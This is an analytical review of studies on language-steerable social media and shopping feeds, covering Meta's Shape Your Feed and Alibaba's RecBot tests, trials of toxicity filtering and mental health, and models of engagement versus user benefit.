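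Users may have given some of the likes to influence their recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) presents behavioural evidence that users change what they do to shape what they will see later. A person who has just asked for painting has an obvious reason to like the first few painting videos, even if they don't want to finish them. Labels such as "From Painting" also remind people of their request and give them an easy way to adjust it, which could affect how often they use the feed controls.

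These explanations predict different things. If the matching is weak, or if people need time to get used to a subject, viewing time should rise the longer an interest has been on the list. If people are liking videos to train the feed, the likes should fall once the feed has changed. If the requests are aspirational, viewing time might stay low while people still say the videos were worth watching. Meta already asks Facebook Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests, so it could compare the answers for requested videos with those for other videos.

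The removal test was an even better opportunity to learn whether steering helps users, because Meta had randomly assigned some of them to a system that delivered more of what they requested. Guo and colleagues report only how well the system delivered requested videos to those groups. They don't say whether people who got more of the videos they requested were more satisfied with Instagram or spent more or less time on it, and the paper reports no wellbeing outcome.

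## Two randomised tests in live commercial feeds

Two other teams have reported how a steerable feed changed people's behaviour over several months, which the Instagram paper did not. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that Meta tested on a social feed in the United States and Canada. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes RecBot, which lets shoppers type commands to the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform. In both tests, the control group kept the company's ordinary feed.

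### A written profile beside the ranking models

Shape Your Feed keeps a written profile of what each user likes and dislikes, and how strongly. Users can add to it by tapping a suggested reason on a post, by typing or picking topics on a settings page, or by talking to Meta's chatbot. Language models then merge duplicates, strengthen topics that keep coming up, remove entries that contradict newer ones and add related interests. Adding interests involves some guessing, since a person who asks for more cooking may not want restaurant reviews.

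When the profile gains a new like, the system searches Meta's stock of posts for matches and stores the ones with the highest predicted engagement. It does this in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. When the system next builds the feed, it takes four steps:

1. Addition: it mixes some of the stored posts with those the ordinary recommender has chosen.
2. Scoring: a language model compares each post with the profile. Posts that fit a like get a positive score, and posts that fit a dislike get a negative one.
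3. Pruning: the system removes every post that scores below a set threshold.
4. Reordering: it ranks the remaining posts by a blend of the profile score and predicted engagement, in the proportions α and 1 − α.

Unlike a blended score alone, addition can bring in posts the ordinary recommender missed, and pruning can keep out unwanted posts however engaging they are. But predicted engagement still determines which matching posts the system stores, and then helps to rank them. Xu and colleagues don't publish the value of α or the threshold.

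### High accuracy when few posts match

The system scores posts while assembling the feed, so the model must be fast. Meta chose Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and had it score all the candidate posts in one pass, which took about a third of a second. A panel of larger models supplied most of the training labels by judging whether posts fitted users' profiles. Meta then trained the small model further on pairs of better and worse answers, some based on real users' actions, such as pressing "Show less".

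Xu and colleagues report that the trained model was right 98.85% of the time. It was right about 99.4% of the posts that didn't match a profile but only 79.4% of those that did. Together, these figures imply that about 3% of the posts were matches, so a program that always answered "no match" would have been right about 97% of the time.

A smaller test with human labels shows the problem more clearly. It had 1,029 examples, and the published percentages fit these counts:

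| | Model's answer: match | Model's answer: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Post matches the profile | 65 | 22 |
| Post doesn't match | 21 | 921 |

The model's accuracy here was 95.8%, while always answering "no match" would have scored 91.5%. Two other measures ignore the 921 easy cases. *Precision* is the share of the model's "match" answers that were right, or 65 out of 86. *Recall* is the share of real matches that the model found, or 65 out of 87. The F1 score combines them:

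F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 was 75.1% on the human-labelled test and 79.5% on the larger test, where accuracy was 98.85%. So on the larger test, when the model says a post matches what the user wants, it is wrong about one time in five, and it misses about one in five real matches.

Training improved the model. On the human-labelled examples, its F1 was 39.1% before training, and an untrained model almost nine times its size reached 60.6%. The larger test is a less reliable measure of the improvement because Meta may have tested the untrained model on a different mix of posts. The untrained model's accuracy, precision and recall in that test are consistent with each other only if about 15% of the posts were matches.

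Xu and colleagues also argue that Meta's existing predictions can't capture what users have asked for. The 90th percentile of the predicted chance that a user would press "Show less" was almost the same for posts that matched the profile (0.208) and posts that didn't (0.199). For "Show more", the corresponding figures were 0.289 and 0.212. They call this difference negligible too, but the figure for matching posts is more than a third higher, which suggests that the existing models had already learned some of these preferences from behaviour.

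### Several months of one-tap reasons

For the live test, Meta randomly assigned adults in the United States and Canada to the ordinary feed or to Shape Your Feed. To let the novelty wear off, the test ran for several months, longer than the system keeps entries in a profile.

Meta limited users in the test to tapping a reason, rather than typing or speaking, so that differences between interfaces wouldn't affect the comparison. For each post, a language model generated several possible reasons for a reaction, based on the post's subtopics or style, and the user could tap one. The control group could choose only from fixed reasons, such as "spam". Where the two kinds appeared together with equal prominence, people chose the generated reasons 76% of the time.

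Another group got the new reasons with the ranking unchanged. The table compares both versions with the ordinary feed, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | New reasons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

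The group with only the new reasons clicked more but didn't dislike fewer posts. This is good evidence that the improvement came from changing the feed rather than from a nicer menu. The fall in dislikes also doesn't seem to come from people giving up on the controls, because they clicked on the interface more than the control group did. The test can't separate the effects of adding, pruning and reordering posts.

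The effects are small. For every 1,000 dislikes in the ordinary feed, there would be about 973 with Shape Your Feed. Xu and colleagues don't report how often people disliked posts, so the number of unpleasant posts each person avoided is unknown.

The effects on people who used the feature may be larger than the averages. Xu and colleagues say that few users give explicit input and that most of the others will get roughly the ordinary ranking. If the people who had tapped a reason produced half of all dislikes, a 5.5% fall among them would explain the whole result. The increase in new interests, which counts people taking up a subject and staying with it, may be even more diluted, because it covers many people who never touched the controls.

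These results are weak evidence about feeds that people steer in their own words. Someone tapping a reason can respond only to a post already on the screen, using terms the model has suggested. They can't ask for posts about birds if the feed has never shown them any. Typed requests could have a larger effect because they are more exact, or a smaller one because fewer people bother to write them.

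Meta has since moved towards typed feedback. *Making it Easier to Create, Discover, and Share Content on Facebook* (2025) announced that people could give reasons for disliking a post or reel. In October 2026, Hutchinson reported a prompt that lets users type the reason themselves. Xu and colleagues don't name the app in their test, and their paper contains no live results for typed requests.

### Typing commands to a shopping feed

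RecBot's users did type. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They report testing RecBot on simulated Taobao shoppers, then describe the live trial without naming the platform.

In one real exchange, a shopper who was shown short skirts asked for "long skirts". Over the next rounds, the shopper asked for light blue, set a budget of "around 200" and ruled out floral dresses. RecBot kept the earlier requests as it added each new one.

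A language model called the Parser first sorts each command into things the shopper wants and things they don't. It also separates strict conditions, such as a maximum price, from looser preferences. If a new command is compatible with the earlier ones, the Parser adds it to them. If the shopper writes something like "instead of", the Parser replaces only the earlier preferences that conflict with the new command.

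A second model, the Planner, then decides which tools to use. A filter removes products that break a strict condition. The others add up a score for each remaining product:

score = α × match with the request + (1 − α) × match with relevant past behaviour − β × similarity to what the shopper rejected

Suppose α is 0.5 and RecBot treats the objection to floral dresses as a taste. The shopper has often clicked on floral dresses before.

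| Dress | Match with request | Match with past behaviour | Similarity to "floral" | Score if β = 0.2 | Score if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Floral blue | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

With the weaker penalty, the floral dress still ranks first, because the shopper's old clicks count for more than their new objection. Keeping dislikes separate, as in Compass, at least stops the word "floral" from bringing up floral dresses. Tang and colleagues report that about 57% of commands on the platform were negative, so the penalty matters a lot.

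To make RecBot cheaper to run, the researchers trained a smaller model on conversations between a version running on GPT-4.1 and a simulated shopper. They tested it with simulated Taobao shoppers, each looking for one particular product. Within five rounds, the smaller model put the product among its top five suggestions 38% of the time, compared with 18% for the best earlier system of this kind. When the shopper switched to a different product in the third round, the success rate fell to 26%, partly because fewer rounds were left to find it.

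### Complaints and sales over three months

The live test compared RecBot with the platform's ordinary homepage feed for three months. These are the average differences:

| Outcome | Change with RecBot |
|---|---|
| Negative feedback | −0.71% |
| Variety of product categories shown | +0.88% |
| Variety of product categories clicked | +1.44% |
| Page views | +0.56% |
| Products added to the basket | +1.28% |
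| Value of sales from recommendations | +1.40% |

Every figure moved in the direction the company wanted. But Tang and colleagues don't report margins of error, significance levels, how many people took part or how many typed a command. Their graphs of daily results use a rescaled axis, so readers can't judge the size of the differences from them.

RecBot followed commands fairly well. In an analysis of about 180,000 interactions, human reviewers found that 88.9% of commands succeeded, and the rate was 87.5% when evaluated by a language model trained on expert judgements. A command counted as a success only if the next recommendations fully met it. This test was stricter than Instagram's, which needed only one matching video, but it is easier to check whether a skirt is long than whether a video is funny without being mean.

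The change in complaints is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues grouped people by how many times they had previously complained about recommendations. Complaints fell by between 2.4% and 3.3% in the groups with low to moderately high counts, with the largest fall among people who had complained 20 to 49 times. Complaints rose by 1.6% in the group with 100 to 199 past complaints.

If the overall fall was only 0.71%, the heaviest complainers probably had a large influence on it. Taking −2.8% as a typical figure for the other groups, and w as the heaviest group's share of all complaints:

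−2.8 × (1 − w) + 1.6 × w = −0.71

This gives w ≈ 0.48, so one group would account for nearly half of all complaints, assuming both analyses covered the same people and period. If this is roughly right, RecBot reduced complaints for most kinds of user but slightly increased them among the people who most needed a better feed.

Tang and colleagues think these users are chronically dissatisfied and need more than better recommendations. Another possible explanation is that people with a lot to complain about complained more because RecBot let them type, whereas the control group chose from a list of complaints. It's unclear whether typed commands such as "no floral dresses" counted as negative feedback. If they didn't, some of the fall in other groups could be due to people typing objections they would otherwise have registered with a button.

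Meta's test dealt with this problem by giving one group the new reasons without the new ranking. A similar group in RecBot's test would have had a text box that didn't change the recommendations. Such a box would have annoyed people, but including that group would have shown how much the box itself affected complaints.

Sales are better evidence that RecBot changed what shoppers did, because they don't depend on how people complain. But the measure counts only sales that came from recommendations. A shopper who types "long skirts, light blue, around 200" into the homepage might otherwise have typed it into the search bar and bought the same skirt. That purchase would count as a gain for RecBot even if the platform sold no more in total and the shopper was no better off.

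### Other upgrades with effects of this size

Live tests of feeds often produce changes of around 1%, whether or not users have new control. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically refines the adjustments a shopping feed makes after ranking. *UGR* (2026) tested a new ranking model on Taobao's "Guess You Like" feed, the same kind of feed that Tang and colleagues used for their simulations. *L2Rec* (2026) reports a test in which a language model improved how the recommender represented people and posts on the home feed of a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users.

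| Test | Could users steer? | Length | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | By tapping reasons | Several months | Dislikes −2.74%, new interests +0.16% |
| Tang and colleagues | By typing | Three months | Page views +0.56%, sales value +1.40% |
| *SR-Agent* | No | One month | Clicks +0.55%, browsing depth +0.34% |
| *UGR* | No | Over two weeks | Users who clicked +1.32%, sales value +2.10% |
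| *L2Rec* | No | One month | Click-through rate +9.24%, reply rate +3.15% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things and the systems being improved were different. A weak recommender is easier to improve than one that engineers have been tuning for years. But a company interested only in sales could apparently do as well by upgrading its ranking model as by letting shoppers type what they want.

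This also makes it harder to know why RecBot worked. It let people make requests, but it also introduced new software for matching products to them, and the gain in sales could have come partly from better matching. Tang and colleagues could separate the two effects by comparing people who typed commands with similar people in the control group who would have typed them, though identifying those people would take some care. It would be simpler to offer everyone the text box and randomly delay when RecBot acts on the commands.

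### What each company counted as success

Xu and colleagues describe fewer dismissals and dislikes as an improvement in "user sentiment", but they report no survey of how people felt. A dislike is closer to a stated preference than a long viewing time, because the person has deliberately objected to something. But most people who don't like a post just scroll past it, and the measure also counts accidental taps. Removing posts that provoke objections could also make a feed blander without making it more valuable.

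Tang and colleagues treat variety as a sign of a better experience because it means the feed is less repetitive. That may well be true for someone browsing, but a shopper who wants one blue skirt might click on many categories because they can't find it.

People usually think more carefully about buying than about clicking, so higher sales may mean that they found things they wanted. The paper doesn't report returns, or whether buyers were still pleased with their purchases a month later. The value of sales can also rise because people buy more expensive things. If RecBot helps a shopper stick to a budget of 200 when they would otherwise have spent 300, it has done what they asked, but the platform's sales are 100 lower.

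## Mental health effects of changing what a feed shows

No randomised trial of a language-steerable feed appears to have measured mental health. Xu and colleagues counted dislikes, Tang and colleagues counted complaints and sales, and the smaller studies mostly relied on self-reports of control and satisfaction. Popowski and colleagues leave mental health to future work but give reasons to expect a benefit. Describing the feed they want could lead people to use social media for a purpose instead of scrolling passively, and earlier research links purposeful use with better wellbeing. People could also ask not to see posts that upset them, or keep separate feeds for news, friends and entertainment and choose when to look at each.

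The closest evidence comes from trials in which researchers changed people's feeds for them. Researchers outside the platforms do this with browser extensions, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024).

The extensions don't work in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Experiments with them also can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants' friends would then see and post different things too. For steerable feeds, the biggest limitation is that participants didn't choose how their own feeds changed.

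Few of these trials measured mental health. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing when they assigned people to X's algorithmic or chronological feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an eight-week Bluesky trial, includes weekly questions about how much people enjoyed the platform but lists no mental health scale. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) is a registered lab experiment on how posts affect wellbeing, with an end date of June 2026.

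### Six weeks without toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested hiding rude and hostile posts and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse.

Their extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. It checked each post and comment with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make somebody leave a discussion. The extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.33. The posts below a hidden post moved up to fill the gap, so nothing showed that it was missing. On Facebook, however, the extension replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment".

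The researchers recruited people in the United States through social media ads and a survey panel, first during the 2024 election campaign and again between May and September 2025. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

| Group | Share of people assigned | What the extension hid | Toxic share of what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 20% | Nothing | 7.6% |
| Random hiding | 20% | Posts and comments picked at random | 7.9% |
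| Toxicity | 30% | Anything above the toxicity limit | 0.07% |
| Toxicity and alienation | 30% | Also language that treats a group as outsiders or less than human | 0.03% |

Before the trial and six weeks into it, participants filled in two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety (GAD-7) and depression (PHQ-8). Each question asks how often a symptom, such as trouble sleeping, has bothered the person in the past two weeks. The answers score from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". As they had planned in advance, the researchers combined the two groups without toxic posts and compared them with the other two:

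effect = change with toxic posts hidden − change without

| Outcome | Effect after six weeks |
|---|---|
| Combined symptoms | +0.15σ |
| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | +0.7 points |
| Depression score (0 to 24) | +0.9 points |
| People with at least moderate symptoms on either scale | +12.1 percentage points |

The margin of error for combined symptoms runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The two scores together rose by 1.6 points, which is like having one or two symptoms slightly more often.

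The 12-point rise in moderate symptoms depends partly on where the cutoff is. The researchers left out the usual ninth depression question, about suicidal thoughts, and scaled up the scores to make up for it. This lowered the cutoff from 10 to 9 on the scale people had answered. With a cutoff of 10, the rise on either scale was 9.3 points.

Even then, the rise is larger than the change in average scores would suggest. At the start, 29% of participants had scaled-up depression scores from 5 to 9, and 15% had scores from 10 to 14, or about 6% of participants per point just below the cutoff and 3% per point just above it. Adding one point to everyone's score would therefore take roughly 5% of participants past the cutoff, but the estimate for depression alone was 10%. The filter may have affected people near the cutoff more than others, or chance may have inflated the estimate, which has a margin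 of error from about 3% to 17%.

### How well the result holds up

The random-hiding group was included to test whether removing posts of any kind disturbs people. The extension hid about 6% of the posts they would have seen, compared with about 8% in the groups whose toxic posts were hidden. Their symptoms were 0.08σ lower than in the group with no hiding, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with random hiding alone, hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.20σ. Together, these figures imply that hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by roughly 0.12σ compared with an untouched feed, the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to switch on a filter.

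The result was similar in the election and non-election periods, among people from the ads and from the panel, with either version of the filter, and whichever questions came first, mental health or politics. At twelve weeks, symptoms were still 0.13σ higher, although fewer people answered and the estimate is less precise. A separate study of political attitudes used the same survey, which raises the risk of a chance finding, but the main result holds after correcting for testing both sets of outcomes.

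The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who joined, because the rest didn't finish the six-week survey or had no recorded activity. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no sign that hiding toxic posts affected how likely people were to drop out. Participants were also unusual in that they browsed mainly on a computer.

The 0.15σ effect is surprisingly large. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two earlier trials in which people left Facebook before a US election. Leaving for four weeks in 2018 improved wellbeing by 0.09σ, and leaving in 2020 improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06σ. So hiding about one post or comment in thirteen, on computers only, seems to have done more harm than quitting Facebook did good. This is possible, because people who quit lose the good along with the bad. But the comparison is a good reason to wait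 for another team to repeat the trial before relying on the 0.15σ figure.

### Why a politer feed might be lonelier

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people who saw less hostility in their feeds also lost a sense of company. A friend's furious post about an election is unpleasant, but you also learn from it what the friend cares about and that other people are following the same events.

The main evidence for this is a 0.34σ rise in loneliness. That figure comes from only about 170 people, because the researchers added the loneliness questions too late for the first wave to answer them at six weeks. The first wave did answer them at twelve weeks, when the difference was just 0.07σ. Combining the two waves gives 0.21σ, which is still statistically significant and probably a better estimate.

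The evidence for other explanations was weaker. People didn't report more anger or fear of missing out, and their beliefs about discrimination and generosity barely changed. They rated their own good qualities lower compared with other people's (−0.19σ), perhaps because they had fewer badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

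The effect also varied between groups of users in a way that fits the idea of lost company:

| People who | Change in symptoms |
|---|---|
| Mainly used X | +0.21σ |
| Mainly used Facebook | +0.17σ |
| Mainly used Reddit | +0.01σ |
| Identified as Democrats | +0.19σ |
| Identified as Republicans | +0.16σ |
| Identified as independents | +0.03σ |

Facebook and X are organised more around people, and Reddit more around topics. Symptoms also rose more among users who got a larger share of their posts from ordinary accounts close to them, rather than from public figures and organisations. Most of the toxic political posts that clearly favoured a party favoured the user's own. On Facebook, 48% of toxic political posts favoured the user's party, 11% favoured the other party and the rest were unclear. The filter was therefore often removing posts from political allies. Symptoms rose more among people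 who saw the other party as evil or less than human.

The trial did not randomly assign people to use Reddit or to have talkative friends, so these comparisons are only suggestive. If losing toxic posts causes the harm, people whose feeds contained more of them should have been harmed more, but the effect was about the same however toxic the platform's posts were. A few posts from friends may matter more than many from strangers, but the trial can't confirm that.

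### Less time on Facebook

The 2026 trial had no period of normal browsing before the filter started, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how the filter affected use. An overlapping team of four researchers had measured the effect of a stricter filter in the summer of 2022, with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. One of them describes that trial in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The filter hid anything that at least two in ten people would probably call toxic. Over six weeks, people spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook, and a combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

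People spent some of the lost time on other social media, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid those. This could be an important benefit if a whole platform used the filter, since each person's politer posts would improve other people's feeds.

The lower use doesn't prove that people liked the filtered feed less, because people can click on posts they would rather have avoided. The researchers tested this in a separate experiment with 4,120 people, varying how toxic a set of posts was. People shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But when asked how much money they would want to read similar posts again, people wanted more money after seeing some of the toxic posts.

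Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in the 2022 trial and worsened symptoms in the later one. These results fit poorly with the expectation that engagement and wellbeing move in opposite directions. A platform that kept toxic posts to protect its advertising revenue might unintentionally spare some users a little loneliness. The results don't cover the people whom the posts attack, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that their trial measured effects only on readers.

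### Five new rankings and no change in wellbeing

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, that altered feeds without aiming to remove all hostility. They held a competition for rankings that might make political opponents dislike each other less, then tested three entries and two rankings of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the trial's browser extension installed for at least a week.

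Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" moved up those showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other ranking did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. "Diverse Approval" replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. "Add News" inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of a person's posts.

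The researchers measured wellbeing with the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. "Experience" combines answers to questions such as whether people had made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them badly. The table shows effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant ones.

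| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other, and how much more comfortable they were having friends in their own party. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of around 40. This effect is small, but Stray and colleagues point out that earlier large trials on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation. Those trials included one by Allcott and colleagues that removed political advertisements.

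The trial found almost no average effect on wellbeing. The margin of error for all five rankings runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, which rules out an average effect even half as large as that of leaving Facebook in 2018. Some people may still have gained while others lost. Many participants dropped out, and only 3,739 answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar with and without a new ranking.

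The people who had worse experiences were mostly those whose feeds had added news or surprising political posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing. The team also had no chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first. The new posts may also have replaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow.

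Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The researchers don't know why X was different. In this trial, as in the others, how much people used the platforms was a poor indicator of how they felt.

The ranking that moved toxic posts down, which about 1,400 people had, is the closest match to the toxicity filter. It changed wellbeing by 0.003σ, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05σ either way, so the trial would probably have detected harm of 0.15σ. However, its scale, the WHO-5, measures good feelings, while the other trial measured symptoms. Unlike the filter, the ranking also left toxic posts in the feed, where anyone who kept scrolling could find them. If the loneliness comes from losing posts altogether, moving them down could avoid it. The smaller trial could equally have overestimated the harm.

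### People who took up a news feed

In all these trials, someone other than the user decided what to change. On Bluesky, researchers can observe people who pick a feed for themselves. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied users of a Bluesky feed that collects headlines from established news organisations.

The researchers compared people who had bookmarked the feed or interacted with posts in it with people who never had, about 165,000 users in all. To make the groups more alike, they used at least 30 days of each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to take up the feed, then compared people with similar chances. They estimated signs of distress from what people wrote, using software trained on posts from Reddit communities about depression, anxiety, loneliness and similar problems.

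| Signs in people's posts | News users compared with others |
|---|---|
| Depression | 51% higher |
| Anxiety | 36% higher |
| Stress | 28% higher |
| Loneliness | 41% lower |

These figures are much weaker evidence than the randomised trials, even though the sample is far larger. People chose whether to use the feed, and someone might turn to the news because a worrying event has just happened. Matching people on their past posts can't correct for that.

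Changes in topic can also distort the measure. Someone who starts discussing wars and layoffs will use gloomier words whether or not they feel worse. They will also write less about themselves, and software trained to detect loneliness from personal confessions may score them as less lonely. News users did say "they" much more often and "I" slightly less. They also posted about seven times as many comments as the other group, so the two groups used Bluesky very differently.

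Pal and colleagues report that bookmarking the feed was far more strongly linked to signs of depression than commenting was. But they compared one bookmark with one comment. A bookmark can bring someone headlines every day for months, while a comment takes a minute, so the comparison doesn't show that reading news quietly is worse than discussing it.

The Add News ranking is a useful check because people got it at random. It made their reported experiences slightly worse but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. This suggests that most of the 51% comes from who takes up a news feed and what they write about. The trial doesn't prove that typing "more news" is harmless, though, because someone who does so might get a much larger dose than 15%.

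### When the user asks for the filter

The toxicity trial's result is the most worrying one for steerable feeds because many people want to see less hostility and could use such a feed to filter it out.

But participants in the toxicity trial hadn't asked for a filter and didn't know they had one. The recruitment ads offered only a paid chance to improve their social media experience. Afterwards, participants whose feeds were filtered were no more likely than the others to say that their experience had changed. People who don't know about a filter may feel left out when their friends suddenly seem quieter. Somebody who has typed "less political arguing" knows why there are fewer arguments in the feed, and can look for them or withdraw the request.

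People who choose the filter still don't see the posts it hides, so they could feel just as lonely if the loneliness comes from no longer knowing what their friends are upset about. They might even worry more about what they are missing. The trial found no increase in that worry, but its participants had no reason to think they were missing anything.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, several ways to give users more control over filtering. A platform could put a warning on a toxic post with a button to view it anyway, or let people set their own limit on toxicity. It could also filter friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures, or let people exempt their friends.

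A typed request could combine several of them, for example "hide insults from strangers, but keep my friends' arguments". To follow it, the software would need a list of the user's friends as well as the text of each post. Perspective scores only the text, so it would not distinguish a friend's outburst from a stranger's abuse.

Most requests in the studies of steerable feeds named topics, and filtering by topic could have quite different effects from removing toxic posts. The Facebook user with health anxiety wanted to stop seeing distressing medical posts, which may be polite. Removing them needn't cut anybody off from their friends. None of the trials tested a change like this, so the result for toxic posts isn't a good reason to refuse such a request.

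The people most likely to want a calmer feed may react differently from the average participant. In the toxicity trial, symptoms rose by 0.22σ among the quarter of participants who started with the most symptoms and by 0.05σ among the quarter who started with the fewest. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a filter could do the most harm to the people who seem to need it most, unless choosing the filter themselves changes its effect.

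A trial could settle this by recruiting people who ask for a filter and randomly making half of them wait a few weeks for it. Everyone in the trial would have asked for a filter, so differences between people who ask and people who don't couldn't distort the result. The researchers could use the same symptom and loneliness questions as the toxicity trial.

It would need many more people, however. The toxicity trial had a standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in its estimate, of 0.051σ with about 660 people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05σ, a little less than the 2020 benefit of leaving Facebook, the standard error has to be about 0.05 / 2.8 = 0.018σ. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the trial would need:

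660 × (0.051 / 0.018)² ≈ 5,300 people

Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to recruit 9,386 participants, which cost over $400,000. Meta could find 5,300 people much more easily among those who already type requests into its apps.

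## When a stated preference is the better target and when it fails

The toxicity trial raises the possibility that a platform with a steerable feed could give people exactly what they ask for and leave them worse off. Feeds trained on engagement can also leave people worse off. Both kinds of feed are optimisers, software that keeps choosing whatever raises a particular number, and somebody has to decide what that number should measure.

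### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. The platform in their model also wants only to make users happy, but all it can see is how long they stay.

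The user in the model has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each post, there is a chance p that the impulsive self carries on scrolling, whatever the deliberate self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The deliberate self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and q is the chance, after each post, that it still wants more. The time spent on a post would have been worth W elsewhere. On average, a visit then gives:

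net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The terms with q cover the part of the visit that the deliberate self wants. The terms with p cover the scrolling after that, when each post subtracts W from the net benefit and adds nothing to it. If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app.

Suppose a post is worth 1.5 and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere.

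| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| More moreish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.20 | 0.84 | 6.50 | 2.88 |
| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| Even more moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

Two of the changes lengthen the average visit to 6.5 posts, but one cuts the benefit by more than half and the other raises it by over a quarter. A platform that tracks only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, session length keeps rising until the user quits.

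Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when users aren't scrolling impulsively. A series of ten instructional videos may hold someone's attention longer than one short video that answers their question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than another feed only if it is more "moreish" (more likely to keep them scrolling on impulse), or if it holds their interest longer while giving less value per post. If nothing is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to the best result for the user.

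The model assumes that the deliberate self's wishes are the person's real ones. It also doesn't include typed requests. A request would help the platform in the model only if it came from the deliberate self, and people can type impulsively too.

### What requests and behaviour each reveal

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) cites a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out that the company's main measure, whether people were watching, could not distinguish someone who got value from the service from someone addicted to it. People may also watch something because they have no better choice. And a recommender that repeats what a person already does is little use to someone who wants to eat better or broaden their taste in music. The paper also makes a moral argument that, because every recommender is built on somebody's values, users should have a say in whose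 values those are.

Some evidence supports asking users what they want. Twitter's algorithm increased the time people spent there, yet Milli and colleagues found that it chose political tweets users wanted less. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of MovieLens users, found that people were better than recommender systems at predicting how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Predicting a rating is easier than writing a request, though, because the person judges one film and doesn't have to describe their taste in general.

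Behaviour has its own advantages. There is far more of it, and it changes as soon as a person's interests do. It can also be slow to fake, because pretending to enjoy a two-hour film by watching it takes two hours. Likes are quicker to fake, though, and Compass showed that software can do the watching. Behaviour also reveals tastes that people can't describe, such as the sense of humour that one Bonsai user struggled to put into words.

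Ekstrand and Willemsen accept much of this. They cite Amatriain's remark, based partly on experience at Netflix, that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always". But if success means that people click or watch more, the comparison favours behavioural signals, because they are being used to predict more of the same behaviour.

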